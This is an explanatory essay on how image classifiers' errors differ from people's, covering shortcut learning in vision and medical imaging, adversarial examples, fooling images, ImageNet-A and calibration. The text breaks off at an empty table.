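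Suppose a person misclassifies 280 of 1,000 pictures. Model A also misclassifies 280, including 140 that the person got wrong. Model B misclassifies only 50, including 45 that the person got wrong. Kappa is 0.31 for A and 0.21 for B, so A looks more human-like. But A makes 140 mistakes on pictures the person got right, while B makes 5.

Model B's kappa is low because the model correctly classifies 235 pictures that the person got wrong. These pictures are no reason to distrust the classifier, but vision scientists want to count them because they suggest that B recognises things differently from the person.

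The share of pictures that a model gets wrong and a given person gets right matters more for trust than kappa does. Treating each average on the 2021 benchmark as if it came from a single set of pictures gives a rough estimate of this share, about 27% for ResNet-50 and about 10% for ViT-22B. Greater accuracy removed most of these mistakes, although ViT-22B's kappa is only 0.05 higher.

The same calculation makes blurring look less useful. OpenCLIP made mistakes that people would not make on about 11% of the pictures before blurring and about 13% after. The estimate is too crude to show that blurring increased these mistakes, but it gives no sign that blurring reduced them. Much of the rise in kappa probably came from new mistakes on pictures that people also find hard.

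Two people would differ in this way on about 11% of the pictures, roughly the same rate as for OpenCLIP and ViT-22B. The models' mistakes can still differ in kind from people's, because many of the mistakes a person makes at a glance are random lapses, while a model may fail on pictures that every viewer gets right.

The choice of pictures can also create or hide a difference. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped or shrank photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. At that point human accuracy dropped by 71 percentage points, and the accuracy of machine vision systems by only 14. The researchers concluded that people depend on features that machines do not use, but they had cut the pictures at the point where people fail. When others cut them where a network fails,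 the network's accuracy dropped sharply and people's changed little.

Nearly all the evidence in this debate also comes from one laboratory, Felix Wichmann's in Tübingen. It supplied the human answers for the 2020 and 2021 papers, the work on image generators and blurring, Xu's comparison and the silhouette test, and Li and colleagues collected theirs there too. The experiments are careful, but they use 16 broad categories and mostly distorted pictures, so they provide little evidence about clear photographs.

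## Why classifiers rely on cues that people do not

Much of the difference between a classifier's mistakes and a person's comes from how the classifier learns. Training rewards a network for using anything in the pictures that predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with the object. Researchers call such a cue a *shortcut* when it works in the training and test pictures but not in the situations that matter. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued that many apparently separate failures of neural networks are symptoms of this one problem. They suspected that living things learn shortcuts too, because researchers in comparative psychology, education and linguistics had encountered related problems.

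### How a background can outweigh a shape

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and its training photographs are split evenly between the two. The background matches the animal in 95% of the photographs, with cows on grass and camels on sand. The animal's shape identifies it correctly in 90%, because some animals are far away or partly hidden. Assume the two cues go wrong independently.

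Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average penalty, or *loss*. The penalty is again the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. The table gives the lowest loss a network can reach with each set of cues. The last column is for a new place where each animal is equally likely to stand on grass or sand.

| Cues the network uses | Average loss | Accuracy on new pictures from the same source | Accuracy in the new place |
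|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| Shape | 0.33 | 90% | 90% |
| Background | 0.20 | 95% | 50% |
| Both | 0.12 | 95% | 50% |

A network that uses both cues weights them by reliability. The background has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and the shape has a weight of ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20. For a clearly visible cow on grass, these add up to 5.14 in favour of "cow", which softmax converts to a confidence of 0.99. For the same cow on a beach, subtracting the shape's weight from the background's leaves about 0.7 in favour of "camel", so the network outputs "camel" with a confidence of 0.68. The background determines the output whenever the two cues disagree, so the shape affects only the network's confidence.

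Training also puts little pressure on the network to get better at shapes. Once it has learned the background, learning the shape cuts the loss by only 0.08, compared with 0.37 before it has learned anything.

Testing on held-out pictures from the same source doesn't reveal that a network relies on the background, because the cows in those pictures also stand on grass. The network that uses only shape scores 5 points lower on this test, but it is the only one that still works on pictures from a new place. If every cow there stood on sand and every camel on grass, both networks that use the background would get every picture wrong.

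Real cues also differ in how hard they are to learn. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises research in which networks tended to learn easy features, such as an object's surroundings, instead of features of the object itself. Vasudevan's panel traced 13.8% of ViT-3B's mistakes to such cues.

### Texture against shape

The best-known test of which cues networks use put shape and texture in conflict. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. They used only pictures that all four tested networks classified correctly. They then combined the two sets with *style transfer*, a method that adjusts an image step by step until it has the layout of one picture and the small-scale patterns of another. This produced 1,280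 *cue-conflict* images, including a cat with elephant skin.

People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said there was no right or wrong answer. Among answers that matched either the shape's class or the texture's class, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither class. There were many of those, because a substantial share of the images were hard for both people and networks.

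Texture is a useful cue on ImageNet, where a network can reach most of a standard network's accuracy without using an object's overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of an image and cannot relate distant patches to each other. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 92.9% for the standard ResNet-50.

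The researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The small-patch network's top-5 accuracy fell to 10.0% when they trained and tested it on the repainted pictures. When they trained a standard ResNet-50 on them, 81% of its answers that matched either shape or texture matched the shape, up from 22% for the same design trained on ordinary ImageNet. This is close to a direct test of the cow example, because the network's design stayed the same and only the predictive value of a cue changed. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures got only 60.2% top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 76.1% for the original. Training on both kinds of picture and then again on ordinary ones eliminated this loss of accuracy.

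In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the main conclusion. They point out that the "textures" in the cue-conflict images also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that style transfer spread them over the background as well as the object. Both could have pushed networks towards the texture's class. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which could have pushed them towards shape. The researchers also argue that the cue a network follows when cues conflict may not be the one it depends on in ordinary pictures.

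They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy people and networks lost. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each photograph. Cutting a picture into 9 tiles and shuffling them disrupts the object's overall shape, and using 36 tiles also disrupts the shapes of its parts. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduces texture, and turning the picture grey removes colour. Twenty people viewed the pictures for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of names instead of icons. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and some of the 12 networks kept.

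| | 9 tiles | 36 tiles | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. Shuffling 36 tiles leaves the texture intact, so a network that needed only texture should have scored much higher than 27.6%. The result does count against the strongest version of the texture claim.

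The comparison between the two cues is weaker, because Burgert and colleagues did not suppress them equally. By their own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues would probably still lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet, and they acknowledge that these edges may affect a network on their own. Geirhos and colleagues had used cue-conflict images partly because networks perform poorly on any unfamiliar kind of picture, whichever cue it lacks.

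In both papers, older networks depend more than people do on small-scale detail, whether one calls it texture or local shape. When texture was reduced, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. Training the same design differently also changes the result in both papers. For example, the two ResNet-50s in the table keep 28% and 62% of their accuracy on the 36 shuffled tiles.

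Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on medical and aerial images. The medical networks depended more on colour, except on a set of chest X-rays that had none, and the aerial networks depended most on texture. This is expected if networks learn whatever predicts the label. A field seen from above is mostly texture, so using texture to classify it isn't a shortcut.

### A few pixels and unusual angles

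A classifier can label a picture correctly for a bad reason. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) defines *overinterpretation* as a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that contain nothing meaningful. The method looks for a small set of pixels that is enough for a confident prediction when the rest of the picture is hidden. If a cancer detector made the same confident diagnosis from the pixels of a ruler alone as from the whole picture, the method would reveal it. An accuracy score would not reveal this reliance on the ruler, because the diagnosis might well be correct.

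The paper reports the problem in popular convolutional networks on standard benchmarks. Combining several networks, or randomly hiding parts of the input, only partly reduced it. But a network may use more than the pixels that are enough for a confident answer. In the cow example, the network that uses both cues would answer "cow" with 0.95 confidence from the grass alone, but it also uses the animal's shape when that is visible.

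The angle of view can also become a cue, since photographers mostly show objects the right way up. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) tested how networks handle other angles. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), it changed an object's pose in three dimensions and used the classifier's own weights to find poses that the classifier would get wrong. Adversarial examples usually rely on tiny changes, but here the object could turn any way. This can prove that such poses exist, but it is weak evidence of how often they appear in real photographs, because the search was designed to find failures.

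*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and Perin, 2024) found that people recognized such objects very well. Six kinds of vision network did much worse, as did Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and SigLIP. Gemini 1.5 was the exception and did very well, so the weakness was not universal even in 2024.

When Ollikka and colleagues shortened the viewing time, people's accuracy fell to the level of the networks. They infer that recognising an object at an odd angle takes extra, time-consuming mental steps. Even with less viewing time, people's errors followed a different pattern from the networks' errors, so a lack of time cannot fully explain the difference.

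### X-rays that gave away the hospital

Shortcuts in medicine can be harder to notice, because most people cannot tell from an X-ray whether a classifier has made an absurd mistake. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept 3,807 X-rays from Indiana for an outside test. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and X-rays there were also labelled as pneumonia more readily.

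The researchers measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined figure is higher than either because it includes comparisons between hospitals. In about 73% of the pairs of an X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gets all of those pairs right, and gave an AUC of 0.861 without looking at the lungs.

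A network trained to tell which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

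Zech and colleagues then tested whether pneumonia detectors would use this information. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was 5% in every group, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
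| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal, the hospital was useless as a cue, and the network did about equally well at home and in Indiana. The more the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored at home, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. Performance in Indiana may have gotten worse, but this is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the margins of error for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

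A network can still rely on such cues when it is trained and used at the same hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different makers, which the researchers realised only after looking through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network could use the make of machine as a clue to the disease.

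A shortcut can even work at every hospital. Many of the NIH's X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat it. A network that detects tubes could score well wherever doctors use them, but it could miss patients who have just arrived with a collapsed lung and have no tube yet. A good average score can hide these errors.

### COVID-19 detectors

In early collections of COVID-19 X-rays, researchers often took all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. This is like raising the background's reliability in the cow example from 95% to 100%. A network that had fully learned the background would then gain nothing by learning the animal's shape.

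DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical system by training a network on 408 positive X-rays, which others had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. It did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of its performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. When they trained on the Spanish X-rays, whose positive and negative cases came from the same region, and tested on the first collection, performance again dropped sharply.

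Other explanations did not account for the drop. Simpler networks failed in the same way, and so did the original network when the Spanish positives were limited to X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

To test particular cues, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left–right markers between positive and negative X-rays. A marker typical of the positive collection raised the network's estimate that the patient had COVID-19, and a marker from the negative collection lowered it. These swaps changed the output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the estimate, although the region's location reflects only how the patient was positioned.

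The network had probably also learned something about the disease, since maps of the regions that influenced its answers sometimes highlighted the lungs. But DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of its performance to real signs of COVID-19. They also warn that shortcuts may explain part of the performance it kept on the other collection. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex in both collections, so if infection rates differed between men and women, a detector could use sex to improve its answers in both without any evidence from the lungs.

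Better data can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. It reported that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes shortcut learning as a problem that is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that more data does not necessarily fix. Zech's and DeGrave's main experiments both used DenseNet-121, a network with about seven million weights, so they do not show whether today's much larger medical models behave the same way. A larger model may be better at finding real signs of disease, but it may also be better at recognising which scanner took the image.

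### Ink and scale bars on skin

Shortcuts have also affected a melanoma classifier approved for sale in Europe as a medical device. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested it on three sets of images of 130 lesions each to see whether the violet ink that surgeons often use to mark skin affected its diagnoses. The ink raised the classifier's melanoma scores and caused significantly more false alarms on harmless moles, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019). A likely reason is that doctors tend to mark the lesions that worry them, so ink and melanoma would often have appeared together in the training images.

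Winkler's group later tested the scale bars that some cameras add to a picture, which a dermatologist would hardly notice except to read the size of the lesion (abstract reprinted in Physician's Weekly). None of the bars significantly changed how many melanomas the classifier caught, but four of them reduced the share of harmless lesions that it correctly cleared to between 0% and 43.9%.

### Answers from memory

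Multimodal models can make a related mistake by relying on what usually goes with an object instead of what the picture shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) altered pictures of animals so that birds had three legs and mammals had five, and asked five models to count the legs. On average, the models were right 2.12% of the time. They also did poorly on five of the paper's six other tasks, including those with altered logos, flags and chess pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 0% of the altered animals, 2% of the logos and 10% of the flags.

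The paper concludes that the models answer mostly from memorised knowledge instead of inspecting the legs. This fits the account of training above, since nearly every dog in a model's training pictures has four legs, and a model can answer "four" without counting. Difficulty detecting the legs may also contribute. Accuracy was even lower for birds (1.01%), and the paper suggests that their thin legs are harder to detect. The cue here is the animal itself, so a model has to recognise the animal before it can make this mistake.

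### Unequal conditions for people and machines

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that some of these differences are weak evidence about how people and machines see. He borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does in a particular test. Babies, for example, know something about gravity, since they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, but they still drop their favourite toys because they lack motor control.

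Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give machines human limits, such as blurry vision. They can give people machine limits, such as a fixed list of answers. Or they can adapt the task to each, as researchers did when they repeated the cropping experiment with crops chosen for a network.

Classifiers must choose from a fixed set of labels, which can make their answers look less like people's. Some networks confidently label patterns of noise as a "crossword puzzle" or a "bagel", which people would not do unprompted. But when Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from a few of the network's own labels, they picked the network's answer more often than chance. The fixed set of labels also weakens the case for overinterpretation, because a network given only a few pixels cannot answer that it is unsure.

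Firestone cites the repainted version of ImageNet as evidence that networks can classify by shape when their training requires it. He is right that the texture result does not show a fixed limit of convolutional networks. But Burgert's experiment gave people and networks the same pictures and used names instead of silhouettes, and reducing texture still lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy much more than people's.

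Firestone's own example of a difference that survives fair testing is judging whether two shapes are the same. In an experiment he cites, nine convolutional networks performed at or barely above chance on this task, which people find trivial. The experimenters blamed the one-way flow of information in such networks, but *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* found that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks of this sort, so the failure may not reflect a fundamental limit.

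*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* found that, on better-matched tests, recent models, especially vision transformers and CoCa, matched or exceeded human accuracy. Their response patterns were also closer to people's than those of convolutional networks were.

Firestone's argument only partly weakens the results on unusual poses. Giving people less time removed their lead in accuracy, which supports the argument, but their errors still did not resemble those of the networks. The argument does not weaken the X-ray and skin results, because they don't depend on a comparison with people. In those results, the same network did worse at another hospital, or changed its answer when someone swapped a marker or added a scale bar.

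Firestone's distinction also matters less in medical practice than in psychology. If a network learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, it will misdiagnose patients even if better training could have taught it to examine the lungs.

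## Confident mistakes and whether confidence scores warn of them

A classifier's confidence doesn't reliably fall when a shortcut misleads it. If it did, a hospital could tolerate a classifier that relies on shortcuts, because staff could check the doubtful cases. Researchers can produce highly confident mistakes almost at will, and the best-known example is the panda that Launchbury showed in his DARPA talk.

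### The panda and the gibbon

The panda picture comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). When they added a pattern too faint to see to a photograph of a panda, GoogLeNet classified the animal as a gibbon. The altered picture is an *adversarial example*. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that the change was too small for a standard image file to store.

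To find the pattern, Goodfellow and his co-authors used backpropagation to calculate how each pixel value, instead of each weight, affects the training penalty. They then changed every pixel value by the same small amount *e*, in whichever direction raised the penalty.

A classifier that simply adds up weighted inputs shows why this works. Its score is $s = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. Raising each input that has a positive weight by *e*, and lowering each input that has a negative weight by *e*, moves the score by

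$$\Delta s = e\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = e \cdot n \cdot m$$

where *m* is the mean absolute weight. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 1/255 in each input, which is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9.

Suppose the score is the panda's lead over the gibbon and starts at 3. With only those two classes, softmax gives "panda" a confidence of 0.95. After the change, the score is −2.9, and softmax gives "gibbon" a confidence of 0.95.

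Random changes of the same size would have almost no effect. If every weight has a size of 0.01, adding or subtracting 1/255 at random typically moves the score by only about 0.015, because most of the changes cancel out. A classifier can therefore classify a grainy photograph correctly and still misclassify an image altered by a pattern fainter than the grain.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The changes to the digits were visible, at a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits easily.

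| Classifier | Altered images misclassified (%) | Average confidence in the wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, digits | 99.9 | 79.3 |
| Neural network, digits | 89.4 | 97.6 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 87.2 | 96.6 |
| Neural network trained on altered digits | 17.9 | 81.4 |
| RBF network, digits | 55.4 | 1.2 |

Training on altered digits prevented most of the mistakes, but the network was still highly confident in those that remained. Only the RBF (radial basis function) network's confidence gave a clear warning of mistakes. This network is highly confident only about inputs close to a stored pattern, so its confidence drops sharply on anything unfamiliar. However, its confidence averaged only 60.6% even on unaltered digits, and such networks generalise poorly to new pictures.

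### How far the linear argument goes

Designers build deep networks largely from linear pieces because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this makes the networks linear enough for small changes to add up. Their best evidence is that different classifiers tend to make the same mistake. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their account does not explain every mistake that carries over from one model to another.

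*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account directly. If the account held exactly, the network would behave as a single linear function across a region containing both a picture and its altered version. The paper found that the two did not share such a region, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the alteration than in random directions.

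For the networks tested, this refutes the strict version of the argument. A looser version could still hold, because small changes can add up across many linear pieces if they slope roughly the same way. The arithmetic shows that having many inputs is enough to make a classifier vulnerable, but not that this is the only cause in a deep network.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) connects these mistakes to ordinary errors on noisy pictures. Suppose a classifier with a linear score gets a photograph right but misclassifies 1% of copies with random noise added. With 150,528 inputs, the smallest change that causes a mistake is then about 170 times smaller than the typical noise, measured as the overall distance from the original. An engineer could move the nearest mistake much further away only by making errors on noisy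 pictures extremely rare. On this view, the panda is a more extreme case of the errors classifiers already make on noisy pictures.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Neither account explains what the faint pattern is. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that much of it is real information about the classes, though people cannot see it.

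They define a *feature* as any number calculated from a picture, such as how furry it looks. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after the worst small change δ:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

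Standard training gives a network no reason to prefer robust features.

In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training picture imperceptibly until a standard network gave it another, randomly chosen class, and then relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the training set looked mislabelled to people. A new network trained only on these pictures got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures right, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing.

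Some of that 63.3% could have come from slight changes to visible features. In a second version, every picture of one class received the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes would answer "cat" for every real dog in the test. The network trained on these pictures still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds for ordinary pictures.

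This is strong evidence that useful invisible patterns exist, but not that they explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that do not use these patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the invisible patterns are, arguing that if they are as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them.

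The patterns may also be more familiar than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people who could recognise the patterns would use them to classify things.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the pattern predicts gibbons in ordinary photographs. The network's high confidence in "gibbon" would then be reasonable given its training, and testing it on ordinary photographs would give no reason to lower that confidence.

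### Meaningless pictures

A classifier can confidently label a picture that shows nothing. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred such pictures by a process like natural selection. A program changed pictures at random, kept the ones that a network assigned to some class with the highest confidence, and repeated this for thousands of generations.

When the program altered pixels one by one, the images looked like television static. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced an image for each of the ten digits that a network trained on digits classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The program was less successful with AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence across the 1,000 classes was about 22%, although for 45 classes the program produced an image that AlexNet classified with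 at least 99% confidence.

A second method produced regular patterns, such as stripes and repeated shapes. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in these patterns was 88%, similar to its confidence in real photographs. Many of the pictures contained a feature of objects in the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Removing some of the repeated features usually lowered the confidence only slightly.

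Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the cause is that a classifier has to assign every possible picture to some class. Each class therefore covers a vast region that contains few real photographs, and a picture deep inside that region can get high confidence without resembling any of them. Goodfellow and colleagues found such pictures without searching for them, by giving random noise to a network trained on digits. For 98% of the samples, the network gave some digit a confidence above 50%, and that confidence averaged 93%.

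Adding a class for meaningless pictures helped only in some cases. Retraining an ImageNet network with 9,000 of the patterns in a 1,001st class lowered the median confidence that new patterns could reach, from 88% to 12%. For the digit network, 15 rounds of the same retraining made no difference. The researchers suggest that the patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

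### People's responses to the same pictures

People may be less different from the networks than these pictures suggest. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed 200 people 48 of the bred patterns. For each pattern, people guessed which of two labels a machine had chosen. The other label came from a different pattern. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

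Superficial matches such as colour could explain that result, so another 200 people chose between the machine's top two labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a golden blob. They tended to agree with the machine on 71% of the pictures. In a third test, people chose from all 48 labels. The machine's label was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the pictures, compared with about 10% expected by chance. People agreed with the machine about as often when asked "What is this?" as when asked to guess its answer.

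The team also used 100 handwritten digits altered to mislead a network. People still saw the original digits, but when asked which other digit the network had classified each one as, they chose correctly more often than chance for 73% of the pictures.

These results show that many of the machine's labels are not arbitrary. They are much weaker evidence that people make the same mistakes, because the people had to choose from a list and could not answer "nothing". Zhou and Firestone suggest that treating people's choices as votes and applying softmax to them could also produce high confidence. But most viewers can lean towards the same label without any of them being certain of it. Someone who picks "baseball" from 48 options for a pattern of red lines is unlikely to be 99% sure that it is one.

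Elsayed and colleagues tested whether alterations designed to mislead networks can also change what people see. They added a layer to each of ten networks to blur the picture as the eye does, then altered pictures to mislead all ten at once. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of noise patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

In one condition, people had to choose between two classes that were both wrong. For example, the picture might show an aeroplane with an alteration designed to make networks answer "dog". People chose the class the alteration was designed to produce more often than chance in all three pairs of classes tested. In another condition, one of the options was right, and the alterations lowered average accuracy. The same alterations turned upside down lowered it less, so the drop was not just due to a worse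 picture. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the alteration the right way up than upside down.

The alterations were about 32 brightness levels out of 255, large enough to see and more than 30 times as strong as the one made to the panda image. They generally did not change people's answers when viewing time was unlimited. So people share some of the networks' sensitivity when they see an image only briefly, but the experiment provides no evidence that an invisible change could make someone with time to look mistake a panda for a gibbon.

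### Unaltered photographs

Someone has to construct an adversarial example, so the panda is weak evidence of how often a classifier will fail when nobody is trying to mislead it. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues looked for failures in ordinary photographs. They picked 200 ImageNet classes that nobody should confuse, such as "Persian cat" and "candle", and downloaded photographs of them from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They discarded a photograph if either of two ResNet-50 networks classified it correctly or assigned more than 15% confidence to the correct class. They checked the rest by hand and kept 7,500 clear ones, a set called ImageNet-A.

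About one in nine dragonfly photographs (8,925 of 81,413) passed the filter. Some of these must have been unclear or wrongly labelled, but failures were common enough that the team could pick 80 good examples and leave hundreds more unused.

ResNet-50's low score on the set reflects how the pictures were chosen. Other networks' scores are more informative, because a typical classifier correctly labels at least 90% of ordinary ImageNet pictures from the same classes.

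| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8 |
| VGG-16 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-50 pre-trained on 14 million pictures | 11.4 |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2 |

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the graduate students who built the set would get about 90% right. The 28.2% score is from 2021, for a network trained only on ImageNet, so it is a poor guide to models trained on billions of pictures. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) already called much larger training sets the most promising remedy. It also reports that locating the object first and reducing the influence of the background raised accuracy significantly.

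Many of the failures look like shortcuts, such as answering "hummingbird" for a feeder. Others are erratic, as when the answer for photographs of a swimming alligator changed from "cliff" to "lynx" to "fox squirrel". Training on adversarial examples did not help. A ResNet-50 with this training scored 1.7%, slightly lower than the 2.2% of one without it, so resistance to faint alterations is not evidence that a classifier is reliable on difficult photographs.

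ImageNet-A tests accuracy more than confidence. Its filter kept only images for which a classifier had low confidence in the right answer, and the classifier's remaining confidence can be concentrated on one wrong answer or spread over many.

### Calibration and abstention

Two measurements show whether confidence is useful. *Calibration* is how well confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. To measure it, researchers can sort pictures into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The version of calibration error that Hendrycks and colleagues use is, for groups *b* of $n_b$ pictures each,

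$$\text{calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b)^2}$$

Suppose a classifier makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 images. It gives 9,000 of its answers a confidence of 0.99, and 8,900 of those are right. It gives the other 1,000 a confidence of 0.80, and 600 of those are right. The first group is almost perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident by 0.20, so the root-mean-square calibration error is about 0.06.

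Even when a classifier is well calibrated, its confidence scores may not help identify its mistakes. If a classifier made 500 mistakes in 10,000 answers and gave every answer a confidence of 0.95, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell from the scores which answers to check.

The second measurement concerns *abstention*, which means leaving an image unclassified and passing it to a person or another procedure. Researchers rank the images by confidence, withhold those with the lowest scores and calculate the error on the rest. They repeat this for every possible share of images classified and plot the error against that share. Hendrycks and colleagues plot accuracy instead, and summarise the curve by the area under it.

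The table shows one point on the curve for a classifier with 500 mistakes on 10,000 images, when it withholds the least confident 10%.

| Mistakes among the 1,000 withheld | Error on the 9,000 answered | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
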